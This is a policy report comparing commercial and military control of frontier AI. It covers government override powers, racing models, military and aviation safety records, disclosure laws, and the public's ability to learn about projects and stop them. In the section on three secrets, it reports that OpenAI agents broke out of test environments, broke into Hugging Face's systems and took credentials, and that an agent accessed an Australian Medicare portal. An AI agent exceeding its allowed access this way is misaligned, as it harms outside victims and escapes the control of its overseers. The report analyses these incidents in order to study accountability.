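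France also has powers like those in the DPA. A 2023 military planning law lets the government make companies prioritise defence orders, and it widened the state's power to requisition goods and services when the country faces a serious threat. The government can also block non-European investors from taking large stakes in AI companies. But European law limits golden shares, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down several for restricting the free movement of capital. A state has to show that the veto its golden share carries protects something like public security and goes no further than necessary.

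Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No American agency clearly has this power. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the Commission can't use it to supervise what the French armed forces do with Mistral's models.

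### Who can overrule management, and who can appeal?

| Where | Who can overrule managers | By what procedure | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president and Commerce Department; Congress by passing a law | An export order can take effect at once. A DPA order must serve national defence. Seizure needs a statute and compensation. | Independent courts, but with little power to review export controls and clearances |
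| China | Party leaders and regulators | Licences, investigations, travel limits or an informal instruction; requisition after a mobilisation order | Companies can sue agencies, but courts answer to the party |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Rulers and their relatives, often as owners or chairmen | An owner's decision | No independent appeal against the rulers in practice |
| France and the EU | French ministers; the European Commission for models sold in the EU | A formal decision under a statute, usually with reasons | French administrative courts; the EU courts |

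All of these governments could stop a company within their territory from releasing a model if they were determined to. They differ much more in how safely the company can challenge them afterwards. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, win in one court, lose in another and keep criticising both the government and the ruling. An Alibaba executive who tried this in China would take a serious personal risk.

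But an appeal only helps if the court rules in time. Anthropic waited nearly six months, from March to August 2026, for the ruling that struck down one of its two designations. The export order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which is too short for a full trial, but an order of that length could still seriously harm a company whose lead over its rivals is a few months. In such fast-moving disputes, American companies have tended to negotiate with the officials who gave the order, so no court decides whether it was lawful.

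## Do commercial or military developers have stronger reasons to be careful?

A state that took over a frontier project might hand it to its armed forces, so it matters whether they would be more careful than a company. On the available evidence, neither is clearly more careful. Companies have more to fear from lawsuits and unhappy customers, while some military organisations have run very dangerous machines for decades with few serious accidents. Both have reason to take fewer precautions when they think a rival might overtake them, and a simple mathematical model helps to explain how much risk they might accept.

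### A model of racing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Their model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability c. All values between 0 and m are equally likely.
- Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
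- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. The parameter m measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If m is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

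Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then face the same choice, and in equilibrium (where no team can do better by changing only its own choice) they pick the same safety level s. Each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d.

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning is worth s and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The total gain is dse/m.
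- **The loss.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by d. The loss is d/n.

In equilibrium the two are equal, so s = m/(ne), capped at 1. Extra rivals make teams less careful because a team's safety cuts add danger only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more rivals. The gain from cutting safety stays the same.

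With m = 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 choose s = 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5, and two states with an enmity of 1 choose the same level, s = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. Both races end in disaster half the time, so having fewer rivals does not necessarily make developers more careful. If the two states could reduce their enmity to 0.5, they would choose complete safety.

These enmity values are made up, since nobody has measured the real ones. Companies don't necessarily have less enmity than states. Enmity measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster, and a shareholder may find the two about equally bad. If the company goes bankrupt, the shareholder loses the same investment whether a rival beat it or its own AI caused a disaster. But executives presumably also want to stay alive. In practice, several AI companies can also make money at once, so losing is usually less final than the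 model assumes.

### How much do the teams know about each other?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more. The table gives the chance of disaster in the same two races, calculated from their formulas.

| Race (m = 1) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, enmity 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
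| Two states, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks to compensate. In the two-state race, even a state with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only s = 0.5.

When everyone knows everything, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If it leads by D, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than D below the leader's level, s. Winning would therefore give the runner-up at most s − D, compared with s(1 − e) for staying behind, so the leader can choose any safety level up to s = D/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.1, the leading company of the five would choose s = 0.25, while the leading state of the two would choose only s = 0.1.

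The real race between companies is probably closest to the last column, because they publish test results for each new model and rarely lead by more than a few months. A military project could hide its progress, but in this example secrecy makes the two states no safer, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can get in the way of building trust.

### Races with more than one round

The model leaves out much of what might restrain a race. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to a rival's earlier choices. The model also has no regulator to set a minimum safety level, no customers who pay extra for a safer product, and no way to verify a promise to slow down.

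Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, and reckless teams move faster but bear the risk of a disaster themselves. In a version described in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the teams also split the income from the AI market in every round, in proportion to their speed. A team that moves 1.5 times as fast as its only rival would get 60% of that income. Companies can therefore profit from haste long before anyone wins the race, whereas an armed force gains little from being early unless it has to fight or deter someone.

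*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit sharing to the original model. A loser who gets part of the winner's profits is less bothered by losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Profit sharing would probably work better between companies than between states, since money can compensate a shareholder but not a government that fears defeat in a war.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents the most relevant model for the 2026 debate about pacing. In it, two firms keep adjusting their speed, from a complete pause to a full race. When the firms are level, they can both pause as long as their AI is only a little more capable than current safety methods can handle. If their AI is far more capable than that, they race. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour slowing down, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out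 a race. If the model is right, rivals should agree to slow down early.

It's unclear whether companies or armed forces are more patient. Neither can be very patient under time pressure, such as when a company must raise money next year or a general expects a war.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their choices depended on how they had started, what their opponent did and whether they feared falling behind, as well as on how much they liked risk. A laboratory game is very different from running a company or an army, but if the result applies there too, appointing cautious leaders would help less than one might hope.

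### Liability, customers and reputation

Armed forces have much less to fear from lawsuits than companies do. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), soldiers have also been unable to sue the government for injuries connected with their service.

Suppliers get some protection too. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. A general-purpose model might not qualify, because the developer designed it for everybody. Even so, a developer probably has less to fear from a lawsuit over a mistaken air strike than from one over bad medical advice.

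Companies also have to keep customers who can easily leave, and a scandal can drive away even those who had no trouble themselves. In an armed force, the officers who choose a product may never use it, and the soldiers who do can't switch to another. The people a targeting mistake hurts most are often foreigners with no say in the purchase.

### Reliability, discipline and secrecy

Unreliable equipment can kill its users, which gives armed forces an incentive to be careful that most software buyers lack. But a soldier soon notices a rifle that jams, whereas a unit that bombs a harmless building on an AI system's recommendation may never learn of the mistake.

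Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects the people who use it. A former senior military official told the outlet that the urgency of deployment might explain this. Pressure to find new targets also grows as a conflict goes on, and a tool that produces targets quickly may look successful whether or not they are the right ones.

Armed forces are also good at making people follow procedures. Under the safety standard MIL-STD-882, US military engineers must eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the rest. The standard also defines thresholds for acceptable risk (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*).

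But discipline only helps if the right rules exist. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. A disciplined organisation will also hurry if its leaders tell it to.

Secrecy can make AI safer by protecting model weights from theft. It can also make people less careful, because they have less to fear from failures they can keep classified.

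### Fear of an enemy

Armed forces have to consider what happens if an enemy gets better AI first. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that China's army has been looking to put language models into its command and intelligence systems. A defence ministry that believes it could lose a war by delaying will accept more risk, as the Pentagon did when it judged that moving slowly was worse than imperfect alignment.

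Suppliers can add to this fear. The Brennan Center quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China, which he blames on excessive regulation and bureaucracy. He may believe this, but Palantir also earns money when armed forces buy software faster.

Supporters of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this on the grounds that racing makes the other side more likely to race and raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the racer too. The argument is strongest if each side can see what the other is doing, because a state will find it hard to slow down if it can't tell whether its enemy has.

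Companies fear their rivals as well, but a company that falls behind can still sell a cheaper product or find a buyer. Some companies also delayed models by weeks or months in 2026.

### The US Navy's reactors

The reactors that power US submarines and aircraft carriers have the best military safety record. They have run for more than 7,600 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that these ships have travelled over 179 million miles on nuclear power.

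The record is impressive but can't rule out a small risk. Zero accidents in 7,600 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 2,500 reactor-years (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the 97 reactors the programme runs today would have about one accident every 26 years.

The figures also come from the programme itself, although federal and state agencies have checked the environment around its sites. A submarine can still be lost even if its reactor is safe. The Navy lost the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968 with everyone aboard, and a reactor shutdown probably contributed to the loss of the Thresher.

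Safety and fighting ability mostly go together in this case. A submarine whose reactor fails may be stranded far from help, and foreign governments let nuclear ships into more than 150 ports partly because they trust the programme's safety record. The programme is also run in an unusual way. Its first head, Admiral Hyman Rickover, insisted that one identifiable person be responsible for everything that could go wrong. A small headquarters still controls design, construction, training, operation and disposal. Sailors spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 weeks learning to run a reactor before joining a ship, where they must qualify again.

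Military motives alone can't explain the record, because the Soviet navy had the same motives and had several reactor accidents. In 1961 the reactor of the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 an explosion during refuelling killed ten people. The Soviet Union built its early nuclear submarines in a hurry to catch up with the American fleet.

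A frontier AI project could copy Naval Reactors' training and single line of responsibility, but the rest would be harder to copy. Physicists understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a language model can. The Navy can run the same reactor design for 33 years, whereas developers replace their models within months. Naval Reactors also controls its technology from start to finish, while the Pentagon buys AI models that others have already trained.

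### The 32 nuclear-weapon accidents

The armed forces did worse with nuclear weapons. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the Pentagon's list of 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980, with critical comments. The list includes fires, crashes, lost bombs and detonations of a weapon's conventional explosives. None caused a nuclear explosion, but the accidents at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 scattered radioactive material widely.

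Fear of an enemy helps explain why nuclear bombs were in the air so often. In the early 1960s the Air Force kept 50 to 70 armed B-52 bombers flying at all times, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, said that five of the six safety devices on one bomb had failed. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a government report by Reese, credits such devices with stopping the weapons from arming. Both accounts may be right, since one working device is enough to stop a bomb from arming.

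Engineers added many new safety devices after Goldsboro. The Pentagon also required two people to be present whenever anyone handled a weapon. But some precautions conflicted with others. After a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb in South Carolina in 1958, the Air Force told crews to lock their bombs in place. This made accidental drops less likely but increased the danger if the aircraft crashed.

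The Air Force ended the constant flights in 1968. Reese attributes this to the accidents, the rising cost, and new missiles that could do part of the bombers' job. Only one of the 32 accidents happened after that year. So the armed forces did learn from accidents, but they gave up this risk only when they had an alternative.

The number 32 is also uncertain. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, note that the official count rose from 17 in 1968 to 27 by 1977, and that it leaves out four failed missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a study in the 1970s found that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons had been involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, though most of these were presumably minor.

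Nuclear bombs have some safety advantages over AI. A bomb produces a nuclear explosion only if the explosives around its nuclear material all go off at almost exactly the same moment, so a fire or a crash will usually wreck the bomb without setting one off. A faulty AI agent may keep working and do a lot of harm before anyone notices. Unlike a bomb, a model can also be copied, and a thief who steals its weights can run it anywhere.

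### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing had strong commercial reasons to build a safe aircraft, because crashes make headlines, investigators can usually find the cause, and airlines can buy from Airbus instead. Yet two of its new 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a bad reading from a single sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly.

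A report by Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed serious failures by both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the 737 MAX. The staff found that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to make extensive efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and that some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had failed to tell the agency about possible safety problems.

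The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The prospect of such a loss should have made the company careful, but its managers had a fixed deadline to meet, while a crash was only a possibility. AI developers are in a similar position when a rival is about to release a model.

If anything, the commercial incentives to be careful are weaker in AI than in aviation. Boeing's victims were its customers' passengers, a few hundred per plane at most, whereas an AI disaster could mainly harm outsiders. Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. No American agency has a comparable power designed for AI models. AI companies can, however, withdraw or repair a model on their own servers in hours, unless they have published the weights.

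### Has anyone compared AI safety practice directly?

No published study appears to compare how carefully commercial and military AI developers work. One reason is that armed forces mostly adapt commercial models, so there are few military developers of general-purpose AI to study.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, compare AI companies' ideas of safety with the standards that engineers developed for nuclear power and weapons during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. He thought experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI.

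Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of borrowing terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and loosening their meanings. They fear that military buyers will accept these weaker standards because of a supposed arms race with China. Their paper is an argument about principles and includes no data on accidents or test results, so it can't show which kind of developer is more careful in practice.

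*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in other dangerous industries have written them for decades, and those by AI alignment researchers have significant limitations by comparison.

More information is available about companies than about armed forces. By late 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their best models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary. The frameworks also differ in how often the company tests its models and what it promises to do about a dangerous result (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

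Outside reviewers gave no company a grade above C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The reviewers called the industry's turn to military work an emerging risk, but the grades have no obvious link to defence business. Anthropic received the highest grade, and early in 2026 its Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI, which accepts all lawful military uses, and DeepSeek, which has no confirmed defence customers, both failed.

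*ARMOR 2025* (2026) also tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on military doctrine and found critical gaps in their safety. This suggests that companies haven't prepared their ordinary models well for war, but it doesn't show that a military developer would have done better.

The Pentagon may not be ready to find such problems itself. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the department lacks proper tests for AI, although it would never field a fighter jet without rigorous flight testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that military uses need such tests even more than commercial ones do. Yet the Pentagon has halved its office for operational testing, as Khlaaf notes in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency,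 unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. She also thinks the commercial models the Pentagon buys would probably fall short of its usual standards for critical systems.

A fair comparison would be to have a developer's safety team and a military test office examine the same unreleased model, and to count the dangerous faults each finds. The Pentagon could probably arrange this, because its contracts already let it exchange information with four developers, but it might well classify the results.

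## What can the public find out about each kind of project, and who can stop it?

Outsiders can't judge how careful a frontier project is unless they can find out what it does, and that knowledge is of little use if nobody can act on it. Under an influential definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens published in 2007, accountability roughly means that others can learn what an organisation did, demand reasons, and impose a consequence.

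A group can have some of these powers without the others. A newspaper that obtains a secret contract can't punish anyone. Voters can punish a government, but only for what they have heard about.

| Power | Commercial project | Defence project |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what was done | Share-sale documents and company reports, if listed; safety reports under state law; documents that the EU can demand; lawsuits and whistleblowers | Budgets and contract notices; freedom-of-information requests; secret briefings for some members of Congress |
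| Demand reasons | Regulators, courts and congressional committees, each within limits; no general duty to explain decisions to the public | Congressional committees and inspectors general; courts, which usually defer on military matters |
| Impose a consequence | Fines, damages and lost customers; withdrawal from the EU market; a US export order, as in June 2026 | Congress can refuse money; the president can dismiss officials; voters can replace both |
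| Biggest gap | Few people outside the company can order it to stop | Few people outside the government know what there is to stop |

### What do companies have to disclose?

A company listed in the United States must publish quarterly and annual reports and announce many major events within four business days. These rules protect investors, so the company has to report a danger to the public only if a reasonable investor would also care about it. OpenAI is unlisted and doesn't have to file these reports.

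State laws come closer to what the public needs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers must also tell the state's emergency office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the normal deadline at 72 hours.

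Much of this information will go to officials but not to the public. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that injures or kills somebody, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

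California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned, on average, in less than eight minutes during the third quarter of 2026. Fines probably influence developers less than embarrassment and the risk that a false report will come up in a later lawsuit.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, which California and New York left out of their laws. An auditor can see things a company would not publish, and can check whether the company did what it promised. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own rules will pass a company that follows weak ones. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial audits, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

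The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so in Europe too the regulator will know more than the public.

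Lawsuits and employees can reveal information that companies would not include in their reports. Each side in a US lawsuit can demand the other's internal documents, which is how Musk's case against OpenAI exposed years of private messages. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report the danger internally. Other employees get less protection under the law.

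#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", and NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

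The accord may have slightly more force than that. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue a company that misleads them, so a developer that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it would take some legal risk, though it could avoid that risk by leaving. The accord also gives the public no right to read the auditors' findings, and the government has little reason to be strict with companies whose success it wants to take credit for.

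### What can outsiders learn about defence projects?

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from the Pentagon, but not from OpenAI. Agencies are supposed to answer within 20 working days. They can withhold classified material and trade secrets, and a contract for military AI may contain both.

The Pentagon oversees its own compliance with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). According to the Department of War's 2026 FOIA report, this is the responsibility of its director of administration, whose office took it over from a former office for privacy, civil liberties and transparency. A requester who gets nothing has to sue, which takes money and time.

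Democracy Defenders Fund has sued the Department of Defense on behalf of The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI (*DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records*, 2026). In a case about a journalist's request for information on AI use, a judge found that the Pentagon had not adequately explained its position, according to Mealey's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says*. Watchdog groups have also asked a court to abolish a Pentagon committee on the "future of warfare", which they say officials filled with contractors who have conflicts of interest, according to Law360's *Nonprofits Say Pentagon Group Flouts Transparency Law*.

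Congress can learn much more than the public. Its armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees can hear classified briefings, question officials under oath and decide how much money the Pentagon gets. But for the most secret programmes, the defence secretary can limit a briefing to the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee. Those members can't tell voters what they heard, and may not have an aide with both the clearance and the technical knowledge to help them ask good questions.

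Congress has used its control of the budget to stop a defence project on data analysis. In 2002, DARPA began a programme called Total Information Awareness to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. After a public outcry, Congress cut off its funding in September 2003 but allowed some of the work to continue for foreign intelligence. Reporters later found that parts of the programme had moved to the National Security Agency under other names, which shows how hard it is to check that a secret project has ended.

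Inspectors general investigate the agencies they work in. The Pentagon's inspector general can see classified records and demand documents from contractors, but can only recommend changes. The defense secretary can halt an inquiry that touches on operational plans or certain other secrets, but must tell Congress why. A president can also remove the inspector general. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

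Staff who see wrongdoing in a classified project can lawfully report it to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees, but they risk prison if they give classified details to a journalist. An employee who leaks information from a company usually risks being sued and losing their career.

The Brennan Center concludes that the armed forces' use of AI has had "minimal transparency". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a partial exception. Federal agencies, unlike companies, must generally give reasons that a court can examine, so the Pentagon had to hand over its memos and defend them, and a judge found that it had skipped required steps.

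### Why do AI laws leave out the military?

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private suppliers as well as armies. EU governments insisted on it because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If Mistral adapted a system for the French armed forces and then also sold it to a police force or a hospital, the Act would apply. Mistral would also keep its duties for any general-purpose model it sells in the EU, because the exclusion covers systems, not the models inside them.

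The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the EU Act, the treaty treats national defence and national security differently. It doesn't cover national defence at all. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

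California's SB 53 has a smaller gap. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might override the developer's duty to report.

Governments defend these exclusions by arguing that the laws of war already apply to armed forces and that public reports would help an enemy. The second argument is a good reason to keep a targeting system's weaknesses secret, but not a good reason to rule out outside inspectors, because a government can give them security clearances, as several countries do for the committees that oversee their intelligence agencies.

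### How long did three secrets last?

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 9 July 2026 and ended it on 13 July, according to a timeline by Fortune (2026). Counting from the first day, the public learned about it in stages:

- **After 7 days**, on 16 July, the victim announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name anyone responsible, because the company didn't know.
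- **After 12 days**, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had done it.
- **After 48 days**, on 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis.

Concealment doesn't explain the first 11 of those days. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* summarises a talk in which OpenAI described what it knew at the time. On the day Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two incidents were the same. It told the public the next day.

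A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would therefore not have helped, but a duty to monitor agents well enough to notice an attack might have.

Hugging Face, the victim, did most to force the disclosure. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had published its account and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew of its own role. By then, keeping quiet would have been very risky for OpenAI. If the agents had attacked a company that didn't notice, or preferred not to tell its customers, the public might have waited much longer to find out.

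Outsiders had less power to demand reasons. OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review, and it brought in the security company CrowdStrike as well as METR and Redwood. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The company had missed several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's own report. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the public mostly has to rely on the company's own account of the weeks when it could have prevented the attack.

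The third power, imposing a consequence, has also been hard to exercise through the law. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988 as an experiment, and it spread out of control. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant to get into other people's computers, even though he hadn't meant to damage them. OpenAI's staff apparently meant to do neither, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. Prosecutors would have trouble proving intent when an AI agent chose the target.

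Schneier also thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He is probably right, which suggests that the consequences of an attack depend partly on whose model carried it out.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If OpenAI had noticed the access at once, a rule like California's, with the same 15-day deadline but also covering break-ins that injure nobody, would have required a report by 3 July, six days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. The report would have helped Hugging Face only if the authorities had published it or warned other likely targets.

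This case also shows a limit of state laws. Australians can't vote in California, and an Australian agency would normally depend on its own logs or the developer to find out what happened.

#### The Pentagon contracts

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI developers were openly acknowledged, and *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) named the companies on 15 July 2025. The public could not read any of the contracts' text until 8 September 2026, 420 days later. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 on classified networks took 193 days to become public, and parts of it are still blacked out.

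The Intercept forced this disclosure by suing under FOIA, with help from a legal non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Even then the public couldn't be sure it had the right document. Biddle reports that the government's lawyer withdrew his confirmation of the clause on "minimal refusal rates", then promised the "correct document" but had no definite date for it. A Pentagon official offered to explain how the mistake had happened and then stopped answering.

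The public has learned about other contracts only from leaks. When the Pentagon announced its agreements with seven companies in May 2026, an anonymous source said that one agreement required human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) does not name the company.

Comparing 420 days with 7 is not a fair way to judge how much more secretive armed forces are than companies, because a break-in, unlike a contract, has a victim who can complain. Companies also keep their contracts secret, and Anthropic described its computing deals in detail only when it wanted to sell shares.

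A harmful military use would make a better comparison. The Intercept reports that an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, in February 2026. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he did not know. The victims' families have very little chance of finding out if the supplier can't.

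### Is state control more democratic?

Voters can dismiss a government but not a company's board, which is the usual argument for state control. This is a real advantage, but it is much smaller when voters can't find out what a project is doing.

The Manhattan Project is the standard example. It cost about $2 billion, which the government hid in other parts of the budget. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading a committee on wartime waste, started asking about one of its factories but dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. In 1944 officials told a few congressional leaders about the bomb so that they could get the money approved without a debate. Voters did not know about the project when they re-elected President Roosevelt that November.

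The need for secrecy from a wartime enemy may have justified all this. But elected politicians made the decision only in a limited sense, since almost none of them knew about it. They regained some control in 1946, when Congress put nuclear technology under a civilian commission, with a special committee of its own to oversee it. Congress could do this because the government owned the project and, after Hiroshima, the public knew about it.

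Elections are also an imprecise way to control how the Pentagon uses AI. Foreigners can't vote in them, and a voter who dislikes the Pentagon's use of AI must weigh that against taxes, prices and everything else. The contracts came out eight weeks before the midterm elections of November 2026, early enough for voters to read about them but hardly early enough for a candidate to build a campaign on them.

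Voters can also restrain a company by electing legislators who regulate it, and the law binds its founders whatever rights their special shares give them. But legislators must first agree on a law, while a president can order an agency to stop. So the public has a quicker way to stop a state-controlled project, provided that people know about the project and the president agrees with them.

### Whom does the public trust?

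In a study the Pew Research Center published in 2025, about six in ten U.S. adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. About the same share had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

In an older survey, reported in 2019 by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, about half of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public's interest. Confidence in university researchers was about the same, and confidence in technology companies was slightly lower, with Facebook last. The interviews took place in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot and before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so opinions may well have changed.

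There is more agreement about rules. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about AI risk, cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also cites a poll in which 67% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters, but the first figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey.

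These questions don't cover who should own frontier AI. Someone who wants strict rules for companies may strongly oppose the Pentagon running a frontier project, or may prefer it. "Safety rules" also sounds good to most people, and support might fall if the question mentioned a downside they would notice, such as losing a chatbot they use at work.

### What could the new Congress require?

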